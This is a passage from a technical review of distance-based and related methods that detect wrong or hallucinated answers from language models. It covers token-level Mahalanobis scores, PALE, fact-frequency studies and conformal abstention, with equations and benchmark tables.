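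These results are consistent with the earlier ones on familiar inputs. The questions in each test came from the same dataset as the reference examples, so hardly any were unfamiliar, and an answer's distance could reflect only small differences in subject or wording.

### A distance for every token

Averaging an answer's tokens into one vector can also hide the evidence, as it did in the toy case from *AP-OOD*. *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models* (Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues, 2025) instead computes the Mahalanobis distance of each token and then averages the distances.

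The difference between the two orders is easy to write down. For an answer with token vectors $z_1, \dots, z_T$ and mean $\bar z$, measured against the same Gaussian,

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} d^2(z_t) = d^2(\bar z) + \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} (z_t - \bar z)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z_t - \bar z)$$

The left side is the token-level score. The first term on the right is the distance of the mean, and the second measures how widely the answer's tokens scatter around their own mean. For example, if the reference mean is 0 and the variance is 1, an answer with two tokens at 3 and −3 has a mean of 0. The distance of that mean is 0, but the average token distance is 9.

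In practice, a detector that averages tokens first also fits its Gaussian to those averages, so the identity doesn't capture the whole difference.

### The model's own correct answers as the reference set

A general-purpose language model has no obvious reference set. Its pre-training data is enormous and usually secret, and Vazhentsev and colleagues argue that the model's performance on that data would be uneven anyway. They use the tokens of answers that the model itself wrote and got right. Their full method has five steps:

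1. Let the model answer a set of training prompts, and divide these prompts into two parts.
2. In the first part, keep only the answers that pass a quality test, and fit a Gaussian to their tokens at every layer.
3. In the second part, compute each token's distance at every layer and average over the tokens. This gives one number per layer, or 32 numbers per answer for Llama 3.1 8B.
4. Compress these numbers to ten and train a linear regression to predict the quality of the answer from them.
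5. Refit the Gaussians using both parts.

The quality test is an exact match with the correct answer on five datasets, and an AlignScore above 0.3 on the others. The method needs two parts because a regression trained on the artificially small distances of the tokens used for fitting would learn the wrong relationship.

The compression addresses the similarity between neighbouring layers, which can lead to extreme weights. Suppose two layers both give a distance of 10. Weights of 0.5 and 0.5 predict 10, and so do weights of 100 and −99. If the first distance rises to 10.2, the first pair of weights predicts 10.1 and the second predicts 30. Principal component analysis makes such extreme weights less likely by replacing the 32 numbers with ten uncorrelated combinations that keep most of the variation.

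With $c_j$ for the ten combinations and $P(y \mid x)$ for the sequence probability of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, the final score is

$$u(y) = w_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{10} w_j\, c_j(y) + w_{11}\, P(y \mid x)$$

Vazhentsev and colleagues tested it with and without the last term. They also tested relative distances, for which they fitted a second Gaussian per layer to the tokens the model generated for prompts from a background dataset.

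### Results on eleven datasets

They used two models, Llama 3.1 8B from Meta and Gemma 2 9B from Google, and eleven datasets. Three datasets are for summarization, including SamSum, a set of chats. The other eight are for question answering, including PubMedQA and MedQUAD (medicine), SciQ (science) and TruthfulQA (common misconceptions). Most datasets provided 2,000 or 5,000 training examples.

The table gives the PRR for Llama, based on accuracy for GSM8k and MMLU, and on AlignScore for the other datasets. The probe is SAPLMA, a small neural network that learns to predict whether an answer is correct from the hidden state of one middle layer. The last two columns use relative distances.

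| Dataset | Sequence probability | Probe | Distance regression | Distance regression with sequence probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSUM | −0.13 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| SamSum | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.41 |
| CNN and Daily Mail | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| PubMedQA | −0.01 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| MedQUAD | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.28 | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| CoQA | 0.45 | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.42 |
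| SciQ | 0.58 | 0.39 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| TriviaQA | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.39 | 0.70 |
| GSM8k | 0.38 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| MMLU | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| Average | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.44 |

For Gemma, the four averages are 0.29, 0.37, 0.37 and 0.47. These are far better than the results for a single distance per answer. The full method ranked first on average among the scores the researchers compared on each model.

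The gain depends a lot on the task. On the three datasets with short free-form answers (CoQA, SciQ and TriviaQA), the full method is between 0.05 worse and 0.02 better than sequence probability alone for both models. Collecting training labels would therefore help little for a model that gives short factual answers. On GSM8k, the full method gains about 0.25 with both models. On MMLU, it doubles the PRR for Llama but gains nothing for Gemma, whose sequence probability already scored 0.78.

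Sequence probability tends to reject long answers first, which makes it a weak baseline on some tasks. On PubMedQA with Gemma, when quality was measured by word overlap with a reference answer, sequence probability had a PRR of −0.53, compared with 0.56 for perplexity, which adjusts for length, and 0.58 for the full method. Switching to perplexity therefore gives part of the full method's advantage over sequence probability on such tasks. Perplexity also had the best PRR for Llama on CNN and Daily Mail articles, 0.24, while the distance regression was useless there.

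The method added 5% to 8% to the time Llama needed to answer, while scores that compare several sampled answers added 315% to 700%. However, it needs more memory, because a covariance matrix for 4,096 dimensions takes 67 megabytes in single precision. Storing one for each of 32 layers takes 2.1 gigabytes, and using relative distances doubles that.

### Layers, labels and the regression

Vazhentsev and colleagues also tested the token-level distance without the regression, one layer at a time, which shows which parts of the method matter.

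With one vector per answer, choosing a different layer didn't help. The last layer was usually the best, and on most datasets the PRR was near or below zero at every layer. Token-level distance did better on every dataset except SamSum, where all the distance scores performed about equally. It worked best in the middle layers, except on SamSum and MMLU with Gemma, where the last layer was best.

Keeping only correct answers in the reference set consistently worked better than using the tokens of all the model's answers, and it raised the PRR by 0.2 to 0.3 on MedQUAD and TruthfulQA. The exact cut-off for correctness mattered much less. Only MedQUAD was sensitive to it, and 0.3 worked clearly better there than the alternatives, because a low cut-off admits wrong answers and a high one discards good ones.

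The regression performed about as well as the single best layer, or better. Its main benefit is that users don't have to know the best layer in advance. On most datasets, 200 to 500 training examples gave results only slightly below those with 2,000 to 5,000. On MedQUAD, GSM8k and MMLU, fewer than 200 were enough to beat sequence probability by a wide margin.

Relative distances helped more with Gemma than with Llama. On MedQUAD, the regression on Gemma's plain distances had a PRR of −0.03, compared with 0.48 for the regression on relative distances. With Llama, the plain and relative versions ranked about equally once sequence probability was included.

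### Checking one claim at a time

A long answer can be right except for one date. Averaging token distances can hide that error, though less than averaging vectors does. If token distances are independent, a single token ten standard deviations above the mean shifts the average of a 100-token answer by only one standard deviation of that average. Finding the false date requires scoring each claim separately.

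In one test in the LM-Polygraph benchmark, a model writes biographies, and GPT-4 extracts the individual claims and labels each one as supported or not. On a sample of 97 English claims, GPT-4's labels agreed with human labels 98% of the time.

Vazhentsev and colleagues ran a claim-level test with Mistral 7B v0.1 Instruct, training the regression on labelled claims. The regression detected false claims with an AUROC of 0.65, barely better than the probability of the claim's own tokens (0.62). The SAPLMA probe was at chance (0.49).

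Claim-conditioned probability, a score designed for this task, did better than any of these, at 0.72. For each token in a claim, a separate model classifies whether replacing it with each of the language model's other likely tokens would keep the claim's meaning or contradict it. The score excludes alternatives that do neither. Suppose that in "She was born in Paris" the language model gave "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "London" 0.3, and "a" 0.2, as in "a small town". The score excludes "a" because it doesn't contradict the claim or keep its meaning, so the value for this token is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.3), or 0.63. Multiplying these values over the claim's tokens gives its confidence.

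Combining distance with claim-conditioned probability raised the AUROC by only three points, to 0.75. Distance therefore adds some information that the probabilities lack, but not much.

### Moving to an unseen dataset

To test whether scores that need labels still work on tasks without any, Vazhentsev and colleagues left out one dataset at a time, trained on 400 examples from each of the others, and scored Llama's answers on the one left out. The hybrid in the table is Hybrid Uncertainty Quantification, which combines ranks of the distance regression and sequence probability. The figures are PRRs, again based on AlignScore or accuracy.

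| Score | SamSum | MedQUAD | TruthfulQA | SciQ | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| Probe | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.09 | −0.10 |
| Distance regression with sequence probability | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Hybrid | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.64 | 0.77 |

The probe was almost no use on new datasets. The distance regression held up better, but on MedQUAD and TruthfulQA it did worse than plain sequence probability, which needs no training. When quality was measured by word overlap, it also did much worse than sequence probability on SamSum (0.21 against 0.45).

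The hybrid had the best average rank, and Vazhentsev and colleagues take this as evidence that it could generalize. But on the first three datasets its PRR is within about 0.01 of sequence probability's, so the evidence for the hybrid is a modest gain on SciQ and a large one on MMLU. The MMLU result is also hard to explain, because the hybrid did better there when trained on other datasets (0.77) than when trained on MMLU itself (0.61). One would want to see that result on a second model before relying on it.

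### What the correctness labels change

Distance scores were originally appealing because they need only familiar examples and no record of the model's mistakes. The method of Vazhentsev and colleagues uses such a record twice, first to choose the reference answers and then to train the regression. The regression can learn that a larger distance at some layer predicts a better answer. At that point the score is an error predictor with distances as inputs, much like the calibrator of Kamath and colleagues, and no longer measures unfamiliarity.

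An error predictor trained on one dataset can also succeed by recognising types of question that the model often gets wrong, much as input distance ranked summaries across datasets by distinguishing chats from BBC articles. This would explain why the trained scores do so much worse on new datasets, though the experiments don't test it directly.

The labels used to fit the distance regression could instead train a probe directly on the hidden states, as SAPLMA does. Without sequence probability, the two methods perform similarly. On Llama, the average PRR is 0.35 for the distance regression and 0.31 for the SAPLMA probe, and on Gemma it is 0.37 for both. The distance regression has far fewer weights to learn, which may be why it does better with a few thousand examples and on new datasets.

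Most of the full method's lead over the SAPLMA probe comes from adding sequence probability, which raises the average by 0.09 for Llama and 0.10 for Gemma. The comparison doesn't include SAPLMA with sequence probability added, so we can't tell how much of the lead would remain. The addition might not help SAPLMA, since Factoscope, a more elaborate probe that uses token probabilities, did much worse than SAPLMA on most datasets.

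### Distances to true and false answers

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bolster Hallucination Detection via Prompt-Guided Data Augmentation*, avoid human labels by having a language model write the examples. Their method, PALE, prompts Claude to write a truthful answer and a false one to each training question. It then passes these through the model being monitored and fits one Gaussian to the embeddings of the true answers and another to those of the false ones. The score is the difference between the two distances:

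$$\delta(z) = d_{\text{false}}(z) - d_{\text{true}}(z)$$

PALE's score has the same form as relative Mahalanobis distance, with false answers as the background, so with squared distances it amounts to a classifier that separates true answers from false ones. It is therefore even further from detecting unfamiliar text.

PALE also keeps only the five directions in which the embeddings vary most. In the image classifier that Kamoi and Kobayashi studied, unfamiliar inputs stood out in the low-variance directions, which PALE discards.

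The paper contradicts itself on what a high score means. Suppose true answers are centred at 0 and false ones at 4, both with variance 1. An answer at 1 has a squared distance of 1 from the true centre and 9 from the false one, so its score is 9 − 1 = 8, and a high score means that the answer resembles the true ones. But the text treats high scores as a sign of hallucination. The paper also describes the embedding once as the mean over all tokens and once as the last token's vector. Anyone who implements the method will have to use their own data to settle both points.

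The experiments used models of about 7 billion parameters from three families. The paper calls one family Llama 3.1, but the sizes it gives, 7 and 13 billion parameters, match Llama 2. An answer counted as truthful if its BLEURT similarity to the reference answer was above 0.5. These are the AUROCs for detecting hallucinated answers.

| Model | Score | TruthfulQA | TriviaQA | CoQA | TyDi QA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
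| Llama, 7B | PALE | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.85 |
| | Perplexity | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| OPT, 6.7B | PALE | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| | Perplexity | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7B | PALE | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| | Perplexity | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.54 |

PALE beat perplexity in eleven of the twelve comparisons and lost badly in the other, Llama on CoQA. On TruthfulQA, asking Llama to evaluate its own answers reached an AUROC of 0.82, well above PALE's 0.73. HaloScope, the method closest in design to PALE, looks for a hallucination subspace in the hidden states of unlabelled answers. Li and colleagues report that PALE beat HaloScope by 6.5% on TruthfulQA with Llama, but their table shows a gap of three points (0.73 against 0.70). The test set has only about 200 questions, so if half the answers are wrong, each of these two AUROCs has a standard error of about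 3.5 points.

In ablations of PALE, using both true and false answers beat using the true answers alone by 11.7% on average, and the false answers alone by 39%. The distance from true answers therefore accounts for much of PALE's performance, which fits the benefit that Vazhentsev and colleagues got from a reference set of correct answers. PALE also did better on all four datasets than an ordinary classifier trained on the same embeddings. Like the token-level distance, it worked best in the middle layers.

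Claude's false answers may differ from real mistakes, however. The wording of a deliberately invented falsehood may give it away, whereas a mistaken model writes as it always does. PALE's test answers came from the monitored models themselves, so the results suggest that enough of the difference between true and false answers carries over to real mistakes. The poor result on CoQA shows that this isn't true of every dataset.

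### Larger models and longer answers

PALE did slightly better on larger models. On the two datasets tested, its AUROC was 0.4 to 2.3 points higher with models of 13 or 14 billion parameters than with models of about 7 billion. Vazhentsev and colleagues tested only models with 7 to 9 billion parameters because they lacked the computing resources for larger ones such as Llama 3 70B. All the models tested are small compared with the leading ones of 2026.

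Vazhentsev and colleagues also kept the answers short, capping them at 256 tokens for maths problems and at 128 or fewer for everything else. If a model wrote thousands of tokens of reasoning before its answer, an average over all the tokens would mostly reflect the reasoning, which can contain abandoned mistakes even when the final answer is right. A detector would probably need to score the answer's tokens separately.

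## Since 2024: does distance show what a model does not know?

Distance scores became good at detecting a language model's wrong answers only after they were trained on examples labelled right or wrong. Researchers disagree about whether plain distance from familiar text can show that a model lacks the knowledge to answer.

### Why distance might measure ignorance

The argument for distance is that a model learns from examples, so it should be least reliable on inputs unlike any of them. If a text's embedding lies far from those of the training examples, the model probably had little data of that kind, and the distance estimates how little.

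To motivate their attention-pooling detector, Hofmann and colleagues write that many researchers attribute hallucination to uncertainty, and that unfamiliar prompts have a lot of the uncertainty that comes from missing data. Xu and colleagues reason similarly, proposing that answers become less reliable once hidden states leave the cone where familiar ones gather.

Some evidence fits the argument, such as the BBC-trained summarizer's worse summaries of Reddit stories and chats. But the argument holds only if inputs that differ from the training data get distant embeddings and a distant embedding means that the model can't answer.

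### Dogs among the cats

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that different inputs do not reliably get distant embeddings. They trained an image classifier on photographs of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, and it classified 95% of its test images correctly. When they gave it photographs of dogs, Mahalanobis distance separated them from the familiar images with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. The embeddings of dogs and cats overlapped almost entirely because the network could tell cats from aeroplanes and trucks without learning what distinguishes cats from dogs.

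The same could happen with text. A classifier that separates refund requests from weather questions has no reason to separate refund requests from cancellations.

Li and colleagues then estimated how much of the error no distance score could remove. They trained a linear classifier on embeddings of both familiar and unfamiliar images, which no real detector could do, using four networks that sort photographs into 1,000 classes. On the harder sets of unfamiliar images, even this classifier couldn't separate the two groups cleanly, and they call its remaining error irreducible.

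That word is too strong, because a linear classifier can miss differences in spread that relative Mahalanobis distance detects. The experiment also used only the last layer before the output. In fine-tuned text classifiers, lower layers often retain information that the last layer has lost.

Some of the error came from embedding directions that don't help to separate familiar from unfamiliar images. The researchers kept only the 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions in which familiar and unfamiliar images together varied most, choosing whichever number gave the best AUROC. This raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than ten points on average. But the 32 directions that helped to detect one set of unfamiliar images made detection worse on photographs of textures and of wildlife. Relative Mahalanobis distance, which is meant to cancel unhelpful directions, brought little or no improvement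 for the transformer networks.

Bayes' rule explains why no single choice of directions suits every kind of unfamiliar input:

$$\frac{P(\text{unfamiliar} \mid x)}{P(\text{familiar} \mid x)} = \text{constant} \times \frac{p(x \mid \text{unfamiliar})}{p(x \mid \text{familiar})}$$

Distance from the reference set estimates only the denominator. In a one-dimensional example from the paper, familiar values centre on 0 and unfamiliar values on 2, both with variance 1. Scoring by distance from 0 gives an AUROC of about 0.86, while scoring by the value itself gives about 0.92, because distance also flags familiar values such as −2. But without some unfamiliar examples, nobody would know that higher values are more likely to be unfamiliar.

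Li and colleagues also object to equating unfamiliarity with epistemic uncertainty, the kind that comes from a lack of data. A classifier trained on unlimited photographs of aeroplanes, dogs and trucks would have no epistemic uncertainty left about telling them apart, yet photographs of ships would be as unfamiliar as before. When they added training images to a small classifier of these three classes, detection by epistemic uncertainty got worse. Mahalanobis distance doesn't have this problem, since more photographs of dogs don't bring a ship any closer. But because the distance doesn't shrink as data is added, it can't be an estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

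Most of these experiments used images, and the paper's text experiment tested confidence scores instead of distances. It used a BART model trained on MNLI sentence pairs, with the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar pairs. At that threshold, the model accepted as familiar more than 95% of pairs from SNLI and more than 92% from QNLI, a question-answering set. SNLI uses the same three labels as MNLI, so accepting its pairs is harmful only when the classifier mislabels them.

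Predicting the next word depends on style, topic and names, so a general language model also benefits more than an image classifier from representing differences between inputs. The result with cats and dogs therefore probably applies more to fine-tuned classifiers than to language models.

### Three kinds of training data

Part of the disagreement comes from the phrase "training data". For a language model, it can mean the pre-training corpus, from which the model learned language and facts, or the fine-tuning set, from which it learned a task or a style of answering. It can also mean the reference set, which an engineer chose to measure distance from.

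Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, write that models tend to give plausible but false answers to prompts outside the pre-training corpus, and nonsense to prompts outside the fine-tuning set. An invented date of birth is an example of the first. An example of the second is "All images are copyrighted", which a summarizer fine-tuned on one publisher's news produced when given another's.

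The table shows which kind of data each score depends on.

| Score | What it compares an input with |
|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, cosine or nearest-neighbour distance | The reference set |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | The reference set, against a background sample such as web text |
| Perplexity under the original model | The pre-training corpus |
| Ratio of the original model's probability to the fine-tuned model's | The fine-tuning set, against the pre-training corpus |
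| Smoothness between layers | The fine-tuning set, through its effect on the weights |
| Counts of documents or phrases | The pre-training corpus |

To show which facts a model doesn't know, distance would have to reflect the pre-training corpus, but most scores measure distance from a few thousand examples that an engineer picked. Pre-training shapes the embedding space, but the score has no record of what the corpus contained. Even a reference set drawn from the corpus would mostly show whether the model had trained on similar text, not whether that text included the fact in question.

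### Near, far, known and unknown

Suppose an assistant answers short questions about athletes and films, and its reference set consists of earlier user questions. If the system refuses every prompt far from that set, four things can happen.

| Prompt | Distance | Does the model know? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "When was the player LeBron James born?" | Near | Yes | Right answer |
| "When was the player Wilson Brown born?" | Near | No | Invented date |
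| A request for a pancake recipe | Far | Yes | Needless refusal |
| A question in a language with almost no text online | Far | No | Justified refusal |

The two questions about players come from Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*. Wilson Brown doesn't exist.

Distance gives the right result in the first and last rows. It works well as a sign of what a model does not know when nearly all the far inputs are also unknown, as when an English-to-German translator receives French. It works badly when the model can handle most of the far inputs, such as legal sentences for the translation model and business reviews for the film-review classifier, which were known material from a new source. Refusing the recipe might still be right if the operator wants the assistant to stick to its subject, but that is a product decision that doesn't depend on what the model knows.

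The question about Wilson Brown is the hard case because its form is routine and only the fact is missing. It differs from the question about LeBron James only in the name. The reference set contains thousands of different names, so its embeddings should vary a lot along whatever directions encode names. Mahalanobis distance divides by that variance, so an unfamiliar name should add little to the distance. The same applies to a real but obscure player about whom the model has learned nothing.

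### How often a fact appears

Some researchers have directly measured what a model had the chance to learn. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) took trivia questions, identified the main person, place or thing in each question and in its answer, and counted the pre-training documents that mention both. For a question about the city where Dante was born, they counted documents that mention Dante and Florence. The count is rough because some of these documents don't help answer the question. When they read one such document for each of 300 questions, 33% contained enough to answer the question and another 27% had some relevant information.

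Even so, the number of relevant documents predicted accuracy well. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around ten relevant documents, and more than 55% when there were around 10,000.

Two checks count against the explanation that rare facts are simply harder. People who could read the background text did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents. The researchers also trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice, once on a full web corpus and once after deleting every relevant document for a sample of questions, which removed about 30% of the corpus. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents but hardly changed on those that had few, because the first model did badly on those too.

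The number of documents that mention the person or thing in the question also predicted accuracy overall, but not among questions whose subject and answer appeared together in fewer than five documents. A person can be famous while a particular fact about them is rare. Because the prompt names the person but not the answer, a distance score computed from the prompt's words can at best reflect how much text about the person was in the training data.

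More recent work also finds that frequency matters. In *NanoKnow* (2026), the open model nanochat was more than twice as accurate on questions with frequent answers as on questions with rare ones. Its accuracy also rose with frequency when it could consult a passage. The survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes failures on rare knowledge as persistent, even though larger models do better on average.

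However, a finished model may still not know a fact that appears in its training corpus. *LMEnt* (2025) tested a one-billion-parameter model every 20,000 steps of pre-training and found that it kept learning and forgetting facts throughout. The number of times a fact appears in the corpus also depends on how a mention is defined. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025), for example, requires the fact's two entities to appear in the same sentence.

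### Counting phrases to predict errors

If the pre-training corpus is public, a detector can search it instead of measuring distance. Zhang, Gotti and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, tried this with the RedPajama models, whose 1.3-trillion-token corpus is public. They built an index that counts how often any phrase occurs in the corpus, then used the counts for short phrases in each question to predict whether the model would answer correctly.

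On questions with no supporting passage, the counts had an AUROC of about 0.6, and the probability the model assigned to its own answer did better on every dataset. On CoQA, where the answer is in a passage, the question's counts had no measurable relation to correctness. The relation between the answer's counts and correctness was curved, and very common answers were often wrong, which the researchers attribute to memorized or stock phrases.

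Combining counts with the answer's probability helped somewhat. On balanced test sets, where guessing gives 50%, a small decision tree's accuracy at telling right answers from wrong ones rose from 75.8% to 77.8% on TriviaQA, and from 55.2% to 73.3% on NQ-Open, another set of factual questions. The NQ-Open gain is less impressive than it looks because a single threshold on the answer's probability already reached 64.2%, with a standard deviation of 12.6 points between runs. The larger tree was also given the question's probability, so part of the gain may not come from the counts.

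The weak result for questions makes sense, because a phrase such as "When was the player" is common whoever the player is. The counts depend more on the wording than on the fact, and distance scores have the same problem. Kandpal and colleagues got a clearer signal by pairing the question's subject with the right answer, but a deployed system doesn't have the right answer in advance.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that counts may capture novelty better than embeddings do, but they did not test embedding distance. No one seems to have compared distance and fact frequency directly on the same questions yet. Researchers could do so for models with open training corpora. They could perhaps also do a rough version for models with secret corpora, using counts from public ones, since Kandpal and colleagues found that document counts from five public corpora ranked trivia questions in nearly the same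 order, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.97.

### Learned guesses

Kang and colleagues studied how a model answers questions in a familiar style about facts it does not know. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and tested it on new questions from the same source as the fine-tuning questions, so that only the model's knowledge of the facts varied. For trivia questions, they measured unfamiliarity by sampling 12 answers from the model before fine-tuning and counting the wrong ones. They did not use distance to measure unfamiliarity.

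Their hypothesis is that a model can't easily learn the right answer to an unfamiliar fine-tuning question, because pre-training has left it nothing to connect the question to. It can still lower its training loss by learning what answers to such questions look like in general. If $s_i$ is the target answer for example $i$ and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss, the best guess that ignores the question is

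$$P_{\text{guess}} = \arg\min_{P} \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{unfamiliar}} \mathcal{L}(P, s_i)$$

The model then falls back on this guess whenever it gets an unfamiliar question.

They tested the hypothesis by fine-tuning two models on a multiple-choice task, changing only the unfamiliar examples. For the first model, the right answers to those examples were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. For the second, half were B and half were C. Both models favoured the right letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions approached an even spread and the second's approached half B and half C.

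The same method can teach a model to decline to answer. When the researchers relabelled the unfamiliar trivia questions with "I don't know", the model gave that reply more often as the test questions became less familiar. When they gave the same number of "I don't know" labels to randomly chosen questions, the reply no longer depended on familiarity. The first result suggests that the model's hidden states differ between questions it can answer and those it can't, since otherwise it couldn't have learned to decline selectively.

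Reinforcement learning, which trains a model with rewards, gave similar results. A right answer earned 2 points and a wrong one lost 3. The model guessed on unfamiliar questions when declining also lost 3 points, but declined when doing so lost no points. This is because a random guess among four options averages 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 3 = −1.75 points, which is better than −3 but worse than 0. When declining scores 0, answering has a higher expected score only if the chance of being right is above 60%.

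These learned guesses are a problem for scores based on an answer's embedding distance. A guess that imitates the fine-tuning answers should have an embedding close to theirs, and an invented date of birth looks just like a real one. This may be one reason an answer's distance was no use on trivia questions in the LM-Polygraph benchmark, although the benchmark doesn't test this explanation.

### Features for known names

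Ferrando and colleagues looked inside Gemma 2 models for information that distinguishes familiar entities, such as LeBron James, from unfamiliar ones, such as Wilson Brown. They took players, films, cities and songs from a public database and had the models complete facts about them. They classed an entity as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the rest.

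They then used sparse autoencoders to find which features were active in the hidden state at the last token of each name. For each feature, they took the share of known names on which it was active and subtracted the share of unknown names. Some features were active almost only on known names, and others almost only on unknown ones. The features that best separated the two groups did so for all four kinds of entity and came from the middle layers. For example, one unknown-name feature was active on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men", and one known-name feature was active on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men".

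Strengthening the unknown-name feature in the smaller Gemma 2 chat model made it refuse almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities, as well as a question about a well-known basketball player. Strengthening the known-name feature made it invent facts about Wilson Brown, whom it had previously declined to discuss. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma 2 and in Llama 3.1.

The hidden states therefore contain information about what the model knows, at least for names, but a distance score may not use it. Suppose one direction separates known names, centred at 0, from unknown names, centred at 4, with variance 1 within each group. If half the reference questions involve unknown names, the reference set has a mean of 2 and a variance of 5 along this direction. Known and unknown names then both have an average squared distance of 1, so the score can't separate them. If the reference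 set contains only known names, the average is 1 for known names and 17 for unknown names.

This is probably part of why token-level distances worked better with a reference set of the model's own correct answers. Building that set requires the engineer to already know which questions the model can answer. A difference of 16 along one direction can still be hard to detect among the differences along thousands of others.

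A model can recognise a name without knowing every fact about its owner, so Ferrando and colleagues looked for features that predict errors, using only questions that the chat model didn't refuse. In an earlier two-billion-parameter Gemma chat model, a single feature, read just before the answer began, separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, the same feature was active on statements like one saying that the cause of a fire was still under investigation.

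### Geometry-calibrated conformal abstention

Xu and colleagues combine a score for each answer with a refusal rule that comes with a guarantee. The score depends on how a hidden state moves from layer to layer. After the attention step, each transformer layer passes every token's hidden state through a small network, the MLP, and adds the result to that state. Xu and colleagues treat the MLPs as the main store of memorized facts and expect them to change the hidden state more when the model has relevant knowledge.

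They track the hidden state of the last token and take four measurements along the way:

1. The contribution is the share of the new hidden state that comes from the MLP's update.
2. The rotation is the angle through which the hidden state turns. Stretching a hidden state doesn't change which next token the model ranks first, but turning it can.
3. The third measurement is the angle between the hidden state and the average direction for reference questions that the model answered correctly.
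4. The fourth is the same angle for reference questions that it answered wrongly.

Two MLP updates can have the same contribution but rotate the hidden state by different amounts. Suppose the hidden state is (3, 1) before the MLP. Updates of (1.5, 0.5) and (0, 2) both have a contribution of one third by the paper's formula, which compares sums of absolute values. The first update only lengthens the vector, while the second also turns it by 27°.

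The method takes each measurement after every MLP and again after the next layer's attention, which brings in updates that the MLPs made to earlier tokens. A model with $L$ layers gives $8L-4$ numbers per generated token, or 252 for 32 layers. The method computes the Mahalanobis distance from these numbers to those of tokens in correct answers and to those of tokens in wrong answers. A small trained model, the calibrator, combines both distances with the language model's confidence in the token to produce a corrected confidence. The perplexity formula turns the corrected confidences into one uncertainty score $U$ for the answer.

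### How the threshold works

Conformal prediction is a family of methods that set thresholds by ranking new cases among old ones. The method scores the answers to $n$ calibration questions that played no part in fitting. If the system is to answer a share $1-\alpha$ of questions, the threshold $\tau$ is the $k$-th lowest of these scores, where $k$ is $(1-\alpha)(n+1)$ rounded up. A new question from the same source is equally likely to take any of the $n+1$ positions in the ranking, so

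$$1-\alpha \;\le\; P(U_{n+1} \le \tau) \;<\; 1-\alpha+\frac{1}{n+1}$$

With 99 calibration questions and a target of 60%, the threshold is the 60th-lowest score, and a new score has a 60% chance of being at or below it.

This controls how often the system answers, but not how often it is right. For that, let $c$ be the number of calibration answers that are correct, and let $1-\beta$ be roughly the share of those that the threshold lets through. Bayes' rule then gives a lower bound:

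$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{answered}) \;\ge\; \frac{1-\beta}{1-\alpha+\frac{1}{n+1}} \cdot \frac{c}{n}$$

Suppose 49 of the 99 calibration answers are correct and 45 of those 49 are within the threshold. The method sets $1-\beta$ to 45/50, or 0.9, so the bound is 0.9/0.61 × 49/99, or 73%. Without refusals, about 49% of the answers would be correct.

The bound holds for any score. If the score were unrelated to correctness, the threshold would also let through about 60% of the correct answers, and the bound would fall to roughly the model's ordinary accuracy. A good score raises the bound by letting through more of the correct answers.

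The guarantee on correctness is also weaker than the one on participation. It relies on $c/n$ being the model's true accuracy, but with 99 questions and an accuracy near 50%, $c/n$ varies between calibration sets with a standard deviation of about five percentage points. In the paper's tests on one dataset, actual correctness exceeded the bound across a wide range of thresholds, which is reassuring only for questions from that source.

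Both guarantees assume exchangeability, meaning that the calibration questions and the new question could swap places without changing the probabilities. A calibration set of trivia questions satisfies this for trivia questions from the same source, but not for medical ones. The guarantees therefore don't cover the unfamiliar inputs that distance scores were meant to catch. A plain distance score could be used alongside the method to detect when the calibration no longer applies.

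### Results and missing comparisons

Xu and colleagues tested three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on six datasets. The table gives the AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones with Gemma 3 (4 billion parameters). Weighted likelihood is a version of the model's own confidence that gives more weight to relevant tokens. The last column is the average token-level relative distance of Vazhentsev and colleagues, apparently without the regression that made it effective.

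| Dataset | Geometry method | Perplexity | Weighted likelihood | Token-level distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.43 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.41 |
| Simple Questions | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.47 |
| SciQ | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| GSM8K | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.69 |

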